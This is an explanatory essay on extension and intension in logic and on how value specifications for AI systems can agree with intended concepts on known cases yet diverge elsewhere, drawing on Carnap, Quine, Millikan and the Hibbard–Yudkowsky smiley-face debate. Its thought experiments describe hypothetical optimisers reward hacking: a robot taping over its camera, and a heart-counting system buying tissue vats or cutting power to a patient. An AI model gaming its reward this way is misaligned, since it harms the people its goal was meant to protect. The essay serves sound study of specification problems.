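# Extensional and intensional definitions in value specification

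## Extension, intension and what a value specification is

The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. The intension of a term is the rule or function that determines, for every possible thing, whether the term would apply to it. Logicians distinguish the two because terms can apply to all the same existing things and still differ in what else they would apply to. The usual example is "human" and "featherless biped", which apply to more or less the same beings in the actual world, although a plucked chicken would be a featherless biped and not a human.

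AI safety researchers also use the distinction. People who build an AI system have to give it a goal, and whatever specifies that goal, such as a page of instructions or a scoring formula, works as a definition of something they value. They can compare the definition with their own judgement only on the cases available to them, but the system may search through options that nobody has considered, and the definition applies to those too.

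### The logicians' distinction

Rudolf Carnap gave "extension" and "intension" their modern use in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). He defined a predicate's extension as the class of individuals it applies to, and its intension as the property it expresses. Two predicates with the same extension have the same intension only if it follows from the rules of the language alone that they apply to the same individuals.

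To make this exact, Carnap used what he called state-descriptions. A state-description contains, for each simple sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation, so it amounts to a complete account of one way the world could be. Exactly one of them is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains the stock example, "human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the true state-description, and in some of the others they don't. Terms or definitions that pick out the same actual things are coextensive. (Philosophers' other favourite coextensive pair is creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys.)

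An intension can also be treated as a function. Carnap allowed this without insisting on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. In *Transworld Heir Lines*, a talk given in 1967, the philosopher David Kaplan (1978) described the intension of an expression as the function that assigns to each possible world the expression's extension in that world. Most people now use this formulation. If $f$ is the intension of "human", then $f(w)$ is the set of humans in world $w$, and the ordinary extension is $f(@)$, where @ is the actual world. Someone who knows $f$ and the facts can work out $f(@)$, but someone who knows only $f(@)$ knows the value of $f$ for just one of many possible worlds.

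David Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, credited the functional reading to Carnap and stated that the function need not follow any simple rule and may have no value for some inputs. Both points apply to values. "Fair" could have a definite intension that nobody can write down, and that intension could give no verdict on some strange cases.

Lewis also pointed out that an intension is less than a meaning. All tautologies have the same intension, since they are true in every world, but it would be absurd to claim that they all mean the same thing. This is a defect for a logician but mostly harmless for someone choosing a target for a machine, because two scoring formulas that agree on every possible case will lead a search to the same result, even if they are written differently.

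Anil Gupta's *Definitions* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) distinguishes three grades of adequacy. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and sense-adequate if it also gives the term the right sense. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, since someone else could have been first. "Water is H2O" is intensionally adequate, on the usual view that water could not have been anything else, but it is not sense-adequate, because "water" and "H2O" differ in sense. A target for an optimiser needs to be intensionally adequate, at least over whatever cases the optimiser can reach, but people can directly check only whether it is extensionally adequate.

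In Carnap's artificial languages, the logician first lays down the semantic rules, which fix the intension, and then has to examine the world to find the extension. People who want to specify a value usually start instead with cases and firm opinions about them, but no rule.

### Pointing and words

A good deal of AI writing uses the same two words differently. Much of this usage goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Extensions and Intensions* (2008), where an "intensional definition" defines a word with other words, as a dictionary does, and an "extensional definition" points to examples, as adults do with children. If someone asks what red is, one can answer that it is a colour, but they may then ask what a colour is. Or one can point to a stop sign, a red shirt, some blood and a red business card, and perhaps point to the sky and say "no". Arbital's *Intension vs. extension*, a page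 from a wiki largely about AI alignment, repeats the two definitions almost word for word.

Yudkowsky thought he got the example from S. I. Hayakawa, and it is consistent with Hayakawa's usage. In *Language in Thought and Action*, Hayakawa advised anyone who has to give an extensional meaning to cover their mouth with a hand and point.

This usage is imprecise because pointing at four red things does not give a listener the extension of "red", which contains every red thing. A dictionary entry doesn't give an intension either, unless it is right about every possible case. Pointing and defining are both attempts to get a listener to classify things that nobody has pointed at or described. Yudkowsky saw this, and later in the same essay he separated definitions from concepts. He wrote that the intension of his "tiger" concept is the neural pattern that processes signals from his visual cortex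 and distinguishes tigers from other things, and that its extension is everything he calls a tiger. This is close to Carnap's account, except that a neural pattern is physical, and two brains with different wiring could compute the same function.

From here on, "extension" and "intension" have the meanings they have in logic. "Ostensive definition" is the older name for teaching by examples, and "verbal formula" means a definition in words.

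### List, formula, examples, concept

A complete list names every member of a concept's extension, which is possible for small closed collections. To show how odd such collections are, Yudkowsky coined a nonsense word and defined a concept as the sentences containing it that he had published by a certain date, so the reader had seen the whole extension. A complete list settles what its members are. Read strictly ("these and nothing else"), it also excludes every future case. This is fine for the signatories of a treaty, but useless for a concept like "dog", which must also cover dogs not yet born.

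People can apply a verbal formula to things they haven't seen before, but the formula may let in too much. "Dangerous yellow-black striped animal" is a fair description of a tiger, but Yudkowsky noted that a listener may picture giant hornets. Some formulas are recipes. Charles Sanders Peirce defined lithium by describing which minerals to look for, what colour they give a flame and how to process them until a globule of silvery metal appears. This recipe uses words to produce an actual sample, so it doesn't fit neatly into either definition by words or definition by pointing.

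An ostensive definition gives examples, and perhaps some non-examples, and leaves the listener to generalise. If someone points at one tiger and says "tiger", the listener may think the word means dangerous animals, male tigers or yellow things. Gupta adds that pointing relies on context even when it is meant to pick out a single object. For example, "the insect on that branch" picks out one insect because the speaker can see only one, although the branch may hold many.

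All of these try to convey the concept in the speaker's head. Yudkowsky claims that neither words nor examples can convey all of it, because it has too much detail for words and no one can point to everything they would call a tiger. He recommends using both at once, but thinks that even then the listener gets instructions for building a concept and may not build the same one. Hayakawa would have gone further and denied that two speakers have quite the same concept to begin with. John's concept of a kettle comes from the kettles he remembers, and Peter remembers different ones, though the difference seldom matters for kettles.

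### Value specifications

A value specification is whatever tells an AI system what to aim for. The intended concept is what the people writing the specification meant, including the verdicts they would give on cases they have not encountered. *How to specify an alignment target* describes getting from the concept to the specification as a series of translations. People start with a rough idea such as helpfulness, write it out in detail, and then turn the document into a form that a training process can use. Part of what they meant can be lost at each step.

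Specifications come in several forms, and it helps to have an example of each.

- A written rule: a company instructs its chatbot never to share a customer's address with a third party. Is the courier a third party? The rule has whatever intension the system's reading gives it.
- A reward function, which is a formula that returns a number for what the system does: a cleaning robot earns points for each square metre of floor on which its camera detects no dirt. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* describes training as the gradual adjustment of a model's parameters to improve such a number.
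- A trained classifier: people label some thousands of photographs "cat" or "not cat", and a neural network learns to sort photographs in the same way.
- A test suite: a programmer who wants a sorting program writes down fifty jumbled lists with the right answer for each, and accepts any program that gets all fifty right.

The classifier's makers gave an ostensive definition, and training turned it into a function that returns an answer for any image, including images unlike every photograph in the training set. On Arbital's account, the network itself, weights included, is the "intensional concept", and its extension almost certainly includes some photographs that people would not call cats. (Arbital counts everything the network would accept as the extension, while the stricter sense used here includes only photographs that exist.) The makers' examples therefore produced an intension that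 nobody chose directly.

The same is largely true of reward models, the trained networks that score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges during training. People rank sample answers, and the network learns from the rankings. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls the result a partial encoding of human values. The test suite is similar. Its fifty cases divide all possible programs into those that pass and those that fail, and one program that passes simply stores the fifty answers.

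Some critics think the difficulty starts earlier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes a normative problem (what should the target be?), an epistemic one (what do people in fact want, and what will actions lead to?) and a dynamic one (what if the target changes?). Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that optimising toward a fixed formal object, whether a reward function or a set of constitutional principles, cannot by itself produce robust alignment, partly because human values are plural and have no common measure. If that is right, there may be no single intended concept to capture. The problem of extension and intension is narrower and remains even if people have settled what they want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also grants this and still finds it difficult to translate what people want into a usable objective.

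### Agreement on A, and the rest of Ω

Let $\Omega$ be the set of all possible cases, and let $A$ be the subset of cases that actually exist. A "case" here is a thing together with its circumstances, so that Kaplan's function from worlds to sets becomes a function from cases to verdicts. Write $C$ for the intended concept and $D$ for the definition, each of them a function that returns yes or no. Suppose

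$$D(x) = C(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in A.$$

What follows about the cases in $\Omega$ that lie outside $A$?

$A$ contains only what exists when people fix the definition and hand it over, because that is the useful cutoff for a value specification. Philosophers often count future dogs in the extension of "dog", and on that convention a chicken that somebody plucks next year is already a counterexample to "featherless biped". Supposing agreement on all of $A$ is also generous, since nobody inspects all of it and full agreement is the best result that checking existing cases could give.

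Agreement on the cases in $A$ does not logically determine any verdict outside $A$. If each of twenty cases outside $A$ can receive a yes or a no, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to extend the agreed verdicts to them, and only one matches $C$ on all twenty. This count doesn't give the probability of error, because people don't choose definitions at random. A definition that fits the known cases for a good reason may well fit new ones too, but the fit alone doesn't supply that reason.

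Patching the definition doesn't remove the question either. Perry's *Semantics, Possible-Worlds* takes from Bertrand Russell the improved formula "featherless biped that is not a plucked chicken", which excludes plucked chickens but would still include a plucked turkey.

Little of this matters for a label that only describes. Its errors depend on how often $D$ and $C$ disagree on the cases that come up. A census taker who counted featherless bipeds would consistently get the human population about right, because counterexamples such as plucked chickens seldom come up in a census.

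An optimiser searches many options and selects those that score highest on its specification. A training procedure is an optimiser, and so is a program that compares thousands of plans before it acts. How common a case is makes no difference to the selection. In the cleaning robot example, now with scores in place of yes and no, $D$ is the percentage of floor on which the camera detects no dirt, and $C$ is the percentage that is clean. The numbers are invented.

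| Option | D (camera) | C (clean floor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Sweep | 60 | 60 |
| Sweep and mop | 90 | 90 |
| Tape over the lens | 100 | 20 |

Suppose only the first three have ever happened. The camera is completely reliable in those cases. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, would call it a "distinction", a test that sorts cases correctly in one environment without defining the concept. If an inspector uses the same camera to report on ten thousand rooms, and someone has taped over the lens in one of them, the inspector files one wrong report. But a robot that can consider all four options and picks the one with the highest score tapes over the lens every time. Its regret, the gap in $C$ between the best available option and the one it chose, is 90 − 20 = 70 points.

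Researchers call this reward hacking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines it as an agent's use of loopholes or unintended shortcuts to maximise its reward without reaching the intended goal, and compares it to the story of King Midas, whose wish for gold killed the people he loved. The paper adds that people also do this once a proxy becomes their main objective.

If $D$ gives a low score to something good, the optimiser misses an opportunity but does no damage of this kind. The damage occurs when $D$ overrates an option by enough to beat the best honest one, and the optimiser can reach that option. A robot that could choose only among the first three rows would mop the floor. This makes the fault hard to see in advance, because a weak search may never find the tape that a stronger search with the same reward function will find.

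## The artificial organ and other thought experiments

The robot that tapes over its lens is a made-up example, as are most of the cases people use to show that two coextensive definitions differ. The heart and kidney example comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning".

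Quine was right to say only that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" are "perhaps" alike in extension, because someone who has lost both kidneys to surgery and lives on dialysis has a heart but no kidneys. Bealer, in *Intensional entities*, uses the same pair but limits it to "well-formed" creatures, which excludes such patients. To show that the two concepts differ, Bealer puts "necessarily" in front of two true sentences, "creatures with kidneys have kidneys" and "creatures with hearts have kidneys", and only the first remains true.

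Quine would not have accepted this as an explanation. He was attacking the idea that some statements are true by virtue of meaning alone, and he thought "necessarily" made sense only to someone who already understood that idea. He used "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" to show that two terms can have the same extension because of accidental facts. A value specification doesn't need a theory of meaning here, because a creature with kidneys and no heart would fit one definition but not the other.

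Quine also remarked that agreement in extension is close enough to sameness of meaning for most purposes. He noted that two rival definitions may be interchangeable in the contexts people care about but not in others.

### The artificial heart

In 1951 no living person had kidneys but no heart. In 1969 surgeons gave Haskell Karp an artificial heart of fabric and plastic, and he lived on it for less than three days. Knowable Magazine's *The heart of invention* describes his case and the better-known one of Barney Clark, a retired dentist of 61. In 1982 doctors at the University of Utah replaced Clark's heart with a machine called the Jarvik-7. He lived for more than 100 days, connected to an air compressor, though his kidneys and other organs gave him trouble. If "heart" means the organ people are born with, Clark had kidneys but no heart.

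No alignment researcher appears to have published a version of this case, which adds some medical history to Quine's pair of terms. A counterfactual case became an actual one, eighteen years after Quine's paper if Karp counts, and the meanings of the two terms didn't have to change. The surgeons were only trying to keep their patients alive, not to refute a definition.

Engineers later gave up copying the heart. Many newer pumps have a spinning rotor that moves blood continuously. The cardiologist Sharon Hunt told Knowable Magazine that these pumps work better because they have fewer parts to break. Most assist the patient's own heart rather than replace it. About 2,500 people in the United States receive one each year, and they generally have no pulse.

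When someone collapses, a nurse or ambulance worker feels for a pulse and may start chest compressions if there is none. Until recently, checking for a pulse was a good enough test of whether blood was circulating. But a patient with a rotary pump can have circulation without a pulse, so the test now gives the wrong answer for a few thousand people.

### Protect every creature with a heart

Suppose some people want an AI system to look after people and animals, and they write the rule "protect every creature with a heart". In 1951 this would have been a fairly good rule. People, dogs, birds and fish have hearts, while tables, trees and bacteria don't. (Jellyfish don't either, but suppose the authors can live with that.)

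To act on the rule, the system needs something to measure. Its engineers decide to count the hearts it keeps beating, and they give it a sensor that detects contracting living heart muscle. In one hypothetical case, a machine keeps a donor heart beating until it can be transplanted. In another, a vat holds a thousand small clumps of cultured heart tissue, each of which beats.

| Case | What the authors meant | Hearts counted | Cost per year | Hearts counted per 100,000 spent |
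| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary person | Protect | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Patient with an artificial heart | Protect | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Donor heart beating in a machine | Nobody there to protect | 1 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Vat of cultured heart tissue | Nobody there to protect | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Buying vats is the cheapest way to raise the count, by a factor of a thousand. With a budget of 100,000, the system could protect a hundred people. If it maximises the count, it instead buys a hundred vats, which score 100,000 but protect nobody, so its regret is a hundred people.

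The case of the patient with the artificial heart shows a different fault. When a definition gives a low score to something good, the optimiser usually just misses an opportunity. Here, though, the low score goes to a person who needs looking after. Clark's compressor runs on electricity, and keeping it on adds nothing to the system's score. If a vat needs the power, the system scores higher by taking it from him.

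A donor heart in a box isn't a creature, and neither is a vat, so a system that applied the rule carefully would ignore both. But the engineers would then have to define "creature" as well, and the system would look for the creature with a heart that is easiest to produce. Fruit flies have hearts and are very easy to breed. The rule was meant to include animals, but presumably not to give a warehouse of flies priority over a hospital.

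Another objection is that the rule is about every creature with a heart, so the system should lose points for each one it fails to protect and gain none for making more. That removes the incentive to breed flies but creates one to get rid of hearts, because a patient who receives a Jarvik-7 is no longer a creature with a heart, and the system can't lose points for failing to protect that patient.

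### Repairs by structure, function and history

The obvious thing to try is defining "heart" better. Biologists have long defined organs in more than one way. *On the Nature of Organs and Organ Systems* (Minelli, 2021) traces the contrast between definitions by function and by form back to Aristotle.

The first definition could be structural, with a heart defined as a hollow organ of living muscle that has chambers and valves. This excludes the vat, since clumps of cells have no chambers. It includes the donor heart but still excludes Clark's artificial one. If the engineers drop the requirement of living muscle, the Jarvik-7 qualifies, because its makers imitated the organ. But a rotary pump has no chambers that fill and empty. The model that former US vice-president Dick Cheney received looks more like a snorkel than a heart, according to Knowable Magazine. A patient with only a rotary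 pump would have no heart by this definition, however well the pump worked.

A definition by function does better. If a heart is whatever moves blood round a body, then Clark has one, the donor heart isn't one while it sits in its machine, and the vat contains none. These verdicts are all correct. But during a cardiac arrest nothing is moving the patient's blood, so by this definition the patient has no heart and loses the rule's protection when it is most needed. A patient with an assist pump and a working heart would also have two hearts, so a system that counts hearts could raise its count by fitting pumps to healthy people.

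The engineers could define a heart as something *capable* of moving blood, but a badly damaged heart can't do that. They could say that a heart *normally* moves blood, but then they have to explain "normally". The philosopher Ruth Millikan built her account of functions around this difficulty. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that definitions of function that leave out history can't adequately handle items that can't perform their functions.

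Her alternative is the proper function. Very roughly, a heart's proper function is whatever earlier hearts did that explains why hearts still exist, namely pumping blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes such functions as what items were selected for, by natural selection or a similar process. A heart in cardiac arrest is still a heart because it belongs to the right lineage, but it is failing to do what hearts are supposed to do. Neander (1991) argued that biology needs this notion of what a part is supposed to do, and that only history can supply it.

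In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a conversation among alignment researchers, one participant points out that it is contentious whether hearts are supposed to pump blood as a matter of fact. Millikan also accepts a second notion of function, due to Robert Cummins, as "different but equally legitimate". On this notion, a part's function is what it now contributes to the abilities of the whole system. So even someone who accepts Millikan's theory can choose between two definitions of "heart", and an organ in cardiac arrest is a heart under her definition but not under the one based on Cummins's notion.

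The historical definition also has trouble with the original cases. The Jarvik-7 doesn't descend from any heart, so the definition excludes Clark again. Millikan's wider theory also gives designed objects functions based on their makers' purposes. On that theory the Jarvik-7 has the function of pumping blood, but it needs something other than ancestry to count as a heart. The donor heart clearly has the right ancestry. The cultured tissue arguably does too, if its cells descend from heart cells, so the definition includes the vat again, even though it was meant as a repair.

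The best-known problem case for historical definitions is a body with no history. In 1987, Donald Davidson described an accidental replica of himself, now known as Swampman, and thought that it could not recognise his friends because it had never met them. Millikan had imagined a similar case in 1984, in which loose molecules come together by cosmic accident and form your exact physical double. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan quotes her earlier claim that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. By the same reasoning, the muscle in its chest moves blood but doesn't have the function of moving blood, so it isn't a heart and the rule doesn't protect the double.

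| Case | Structure (living muscle with chambers) | Function (moves blood round a body) | History (descends from hearts) | What the authors meant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary person | Heart | Heart | Heart | Protect |
| Patient with an artificial heart | No heart | Heart | No heart | Protect |
| Donor heart in a machine | Heart | No heart | Heart | Nobody to protect |
| Vat of cultured tissue | No heart | No heart | Heart, arguably | Nobody to protect |
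| Person in cardiac arrest | Heart | No heart | Heart | Protect |
| Accidental double | Heart | Heart | No heart | Disputed |

Millikan can accept her verdict on the double because she offered a theoretical definition, which she defended by its usefulness for grouping phenomena that a theory can then explain. She was not trying to capture what people mean by "function". The people who wrote the rule can't use that defence, because they want the system to follow exactly what they mean. *Millikan's Historical Kinds* states that if a functional role defines the category "heart", and functions are historical, then what counts as a heart depends on where it came from. That may be right for biology, but nobody deciding whether to save a patient asks where the heart came from.

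### The word and the concept

All of these repairs assume that the trouble lies in the word "heart", but the people who wrote the rule wanted the system to protect Clark because he was a person. They would still want this if every surgeon and philosopher agreed that the Jarvik-7 wasn't a heart. The functional definition happened to get the first four cases right without mentioning anything that makes Clark worth protecting.

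"Creature with a heart" was what *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails* calls a "sufficient pointer", a description that picks out the intended things from among the objects that exist at the time. The essay's example is the proposal that an AI should maximise complexity. Today, complex things and things that humans value overlap a great deal, so complexity points to value fairly well. But an AI with complexity as its goal would fill the world with worthless complex things. The essay concludes that when people name something they want an AI to preserve, one should treat the name as a pointer to what they value now, and then work out how to extend it to new circumstances.

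A system that learns from people can therefore track either the word, by learning where speakers apply "heart", or the concept that led someone to use the word in a rule. The record of past uses is much better evidence about the word than about the concept. Even for the word it is limited, because it contains only the cases that speakers met. For most of history, everything that people literally called a heart was alive, was made of muscle, had grown in a body, and pumped blood in beats. Those properties always came together, so nobody could have worked out from the record which of them a thing needs to be a heart.

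When a device had some of a heart's properties but not others, speakers had to decide what to call it. Philosophers call a word's lack of settled rules for such cases its open texture. A 1954 medical review used "artificial heart" for a machine outside the body that had kept a patient alive for 26 minutes during surgery. Fifteen years later, people used the same phrase for the device in Karp's chest. Learning to predict all of this usage correctly would teach a system what people call a heart, but not whether to keep Clark's compressor running.

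Stuart Armstrong's notion of a "distinction" also illustrates the gap. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes someone who grew up where all the dogs were small and black, and nothing else of that size was black. The test "is it small and black?" therefore identified dogs correctly. This person later encounters white poodles and small black rocks elsewhere. Anyone who has learnt what a dog is will recognise the poodles as dogs, but the test excludes them and counts the rocks as dogs.

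The essay adds that the order in which people meet new cases can affect what the concept ends up covering. If they first meet wolves and Saint Bernards, they may stretch "dog" to include wolves, get used to the broader meaning, and extend it further. One reader found this plausible in general but not for dogs. It is easy to imagine for hearts, where the first devices imitated the organ and spinning rotors came later. If doctors had started with a rotor, perhaps they would have called it a pump and never an artificial heart, though the patients would have needed protection just as much.

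### The featherless biped and Gettier's cases

In the oldest example of this form, Plato is supposed to have defined man as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic then plucked a chicken, brought it to Plato's Academy and said it was Plato's man. The Academy added "with broad flat nails" to the definition.

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* points out that Plato didn't stop to consider arguments that a plucked chicken might be human. He rejected the chicken at once and then changed the formula to justify the rejection, so he must have judged the chicken by something other than the formula. In the notation used earlier, the formula was $D$, and Plato had $C$ in his head the whole time, whereas a system that has only $D$ has no basis for rejecting the chicken.

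*AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails* compares Diogenes to an AI because, by plucking a chicken, he created a new object that satisfied Plato's definition. With enough resources and persistence, someone could also have made a creature with broad flat nails that wasn't human. Diogenes resembles an optimiser more closely than the surgeons in Utah do, because they weren't trying to satisfy a definition. The comparison is still imperfect, since Diogenes knew what Plato meant and was trying to embarrass him, whereas an optimiser will produce the plucked chicken if it scores well, without needing to know what Plato meant.

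The most famous modern example concerns knowledge, which philosophers had long defined as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases against the definition. In one of them, Smith has applied for a job and has strong evidence that Jones will get it. He has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most people don't think it is knowledge.

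Philosophers then revised their definition in response to counterexamples, as the Academy had, but for much longer. *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* describes a series of new definitions of knowledge and new counterexamples to them, which the philosopher Brian Weatherson called a merry-go-round. The same thing happened on a small scale in the comments under the essay. One reader wrote that philosophers had finally found a definition that worked, since he couldn't think of a scenario where it gave the wrong answer. He later edited his comment to say that he was wrong, because another reader had thought of one.

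Smith's belief, the plucked chicken, the vat of heart tissue and the molecular smiling faces that alignment researchers have argued about are all cases $x$ for which $D(x)$ is yes and $C(x)$ is no. For Clark, $D(x)$ is no and $C(x)$ is yes. Gettier's cases are less far-fetched than they look. Someone must at some point have read the right time from a stopped clock, so the old definition of knowledge had probably failed on actual cases for centuries without anyone remarking on it.

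### What a counterexample can prove

A single case on which $D$ and $C$ disagree proves that they are different functions, however rare or hard to bring about it is, as long as the case is possible and people agree on the verdict. Clark clearly satisfies both conditions. The accidental double doesn't, because Millikan accepts the verdict that is supposed to refute her. The double shows that a historical definition and a structural one differ, which nobody denied, but not which of them matches what people mean.

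The verdict can also depend on how someone describes the case. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* (2026) retells the story so that Diogenes is gripping a small pale fellow by the neck and arguing that he is too stupid to be human. Most people would then side with the fellow. The essay reports a trial of this description on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model's response mentioned the resemblance to the story of Plato and Diogenes, but still treated the small pale fellow as human and never raised the possibility that he was a chicken. This was one informal trial by someone proposing a research programme to fix the problem. A commenter also objected, reasonably, that the people in the Academy could see the bird while the model had only a few words to go on. Even so, a system that receives its cases as descriptions is exposed to this problem, because a description can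 leave out the one feature that would have decided the case.

*Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* raises the more general doubt that most arguments about definitions are a waste of time. Two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it can stop using the word "sound" and say whether they mean vibrations or an experience, which leaves them nothing to argue about. The doubt is justified when the question is whether the Jarvik-7 is "really" a heart. But when an optimiser acts on a definition, the choice of definition decides whether Clark's compressor stays on, and that disagreement remains even if everyone stops saying "heart".

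A counterexample can't prove that an optimiser will reach it. Like the tape over the lens, the case has to be within reach and outscore the honest options, and here it has to do so after costs. The accidental double is out of reach, since no plan includes a cosmic accident. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* calls it a thermodynamic miracle, and its author is mostly willing to accept an odd verdict about it for that reason. (A body that a machine designed and assembled from scratch would need no miracle, and it might raise some of the same questions about history.)

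The counting rule wrongly includes donor hearts, but at 5,000 a year each they are an expensive way to raise the count. A system that could choose only between donor hearts and ordinary people would protect the people, and its behaviour would look well aligned. The system chooses the vats only because each clump of tissue costs 1 a year. If a clump cost more than 1,000, the same system with the same faulty definition would spend its whole budget on people. The thought experiment can't establish what the tissue would actually cost, and the price may fall after the engineers have checked the system.

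## The dispute over smiling faces

The molecular smiling faces come from an argument between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They were arguing on a mailing list by 2003, and others were still debating it in 2024. Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise and value human happiness, and he defended the idea at length, whereas nobody has seriously proposed protecting creatures by counting hearts.

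### Happiness as a learned value

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for a computer graphics periodical, Hibbard (2001) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as the law that a robot may not injure a human being. He thought all such laws were ambiguous and worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes", so he proposed teaching machines by example. People would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that led to it. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and would value the happiness they predicted.

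This replaces a verbal formula with an ostensive definition. In the same column, Hibbard warned against giving machines a single number to maximise, such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also suggested that machines should value people's health and wealth, so he never proposed smiles as the only target.

Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that a euphoria drug would satisfy a machine with these values, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied on 30 May 2003 that an intelligent mind has a model of the world rather than simply reacting to immediate signals, and that this model would connect happiness with family life, food, friends, freedom and meaningful work. He added that he loved the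 sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

The example helps Hibbard less than he thought. He presumably cared about his wife as well as the sound, so he had a reason to reject the tape recording that a machine might not have. If a machine values only what its recogniser reports, it can have an excellent model of family life and use it only to predict those reports. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any definition of values concrete enough for a machine to use. This is nearly right, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

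### Telling things apart and classifying them

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks. He quoted Hibbard's column and asked whether a superintelligence with those values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces.

In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of criticising an idea that Hibbard had since replaced, of confusing it with a failed army experiment, and of assuming a poor implementation. He wrote that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will also be possible to build recognisers that are more accurate than people and "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley-faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a web page for readers of Yudkowsky's chapter, Hibbard (2006) restated this as a contradiction in Yudkowsky's scenario, where a machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent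 to distinguish a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

Yudkowsky agreed in an email of 12 June 2006 that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. Even an ordinary neural network could, because different pictures are different strings of 1s and 0s, which a program can compare. But the pictures don't contain the information needed to sort them into good and bad examples of happiness.

A machine could tell a human smile from a smiley face and still count both as smiles, just as a teapot collector can tell china from steel and still count both as teapots. There is no contradiction in an intelligent machine doing this, unless "intelligent" means "classifies things as people do". Some critics object to the way this argument uses the word. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which calls the scenario "The Smiley Tiling Berserker", criticizes a "strange definition" of intelligence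 in a related argument. Whichever definition people use, a machine that is merely good at achieving whatever goal it has would be dangerous.

Hibbard then gave a better reply in his email of 15 June 2006. He accepted that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do" and said it could learn to if its designers rewarded it for agreeing with people about classifications. Nearly everyone agrees that a molecular smiley-face isn't a human, so the machine would learn that too.

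He had proposed a design along these lines in 2004. One set of learning processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement, and keep learning as people changed. Another would learn how to behave, rewarded by happiness. By June 2006 he had explicitly repudiated the hard-wired recogniser of 2001.

This does supply the missing information for any case that people have judged. Yudkowsky objected that a machine has to recognise agreement as well as happiness, and it might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. He also argued, in an email of 6 June 2006, that the correction could come too late. A young machine can't make molecular smiley-faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they don't count. Once it can make them, it makes so many that they outweigh the programmers' frowns.

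The second objection would be much weaker if the machine had to describe each plan to people and wait for their verdict. The passage Hibbard quoted from his 2004 design does not include this requirement.

In an email of 7 June 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version instead. In that version, the machine recognises emotions as accurately as any human, and it models what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another. It counts dead people as maximally unhappy, gives unhappiness extra weight, and gets no benefit from merely changing the number of people. Robin Lee Powell, another list member, replied that such a machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine would share their view.

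Several of Hibbard's conditions rule out a bad way of scoring well that somebody had already thought of, just as adding "that is not a plucked chicken" to Plato's definition fixes one fault in it. His answer to Powell was more general, because it relied on the machine having the whole human concept of a satisfying life. But the dispute was about whether the machine would have that concept.

### The tanks and the two labellings

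Yudkowsky (2008) set out his side in full in *Magical Categories*, beginning with the army experiment that Hibbard had complained about. Researchers supposedly wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it classified all the rest correctly. But when the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather.

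Yudkowsky had come across several versions of this story but never an original source, and he wrote that it "might or might not be fact". The story therefore isn't evidence that the failure happened, but it clearly describes a possible one. The researchers were right to test the network on photographs it hadn't seen, but the test didn't reveal the problem because those photographs had the same link between tanks and clouds.

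Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a primitive network like the army's. Yudkowsky replied that even a planet-sized network would have made the same mistake if it had learned from those photographs. He also imagined the reverse case, in which the researchers wanted to tell cloudy days from sunny ones and were annoyed to get a tank detector. The photographs and labels would be the same in both cases, so they don't determine which network is the stupid one. Yudkowsky's argument is correct if the network has only those photographs. But a superintelligence would know much more, including what armies want, and Hibbard was relying on that knowledge.

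The essay's main example has eleven labelled training pictures and eleven new ones:

| Pictures | Labelling people would want | Another labelling that fits the training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
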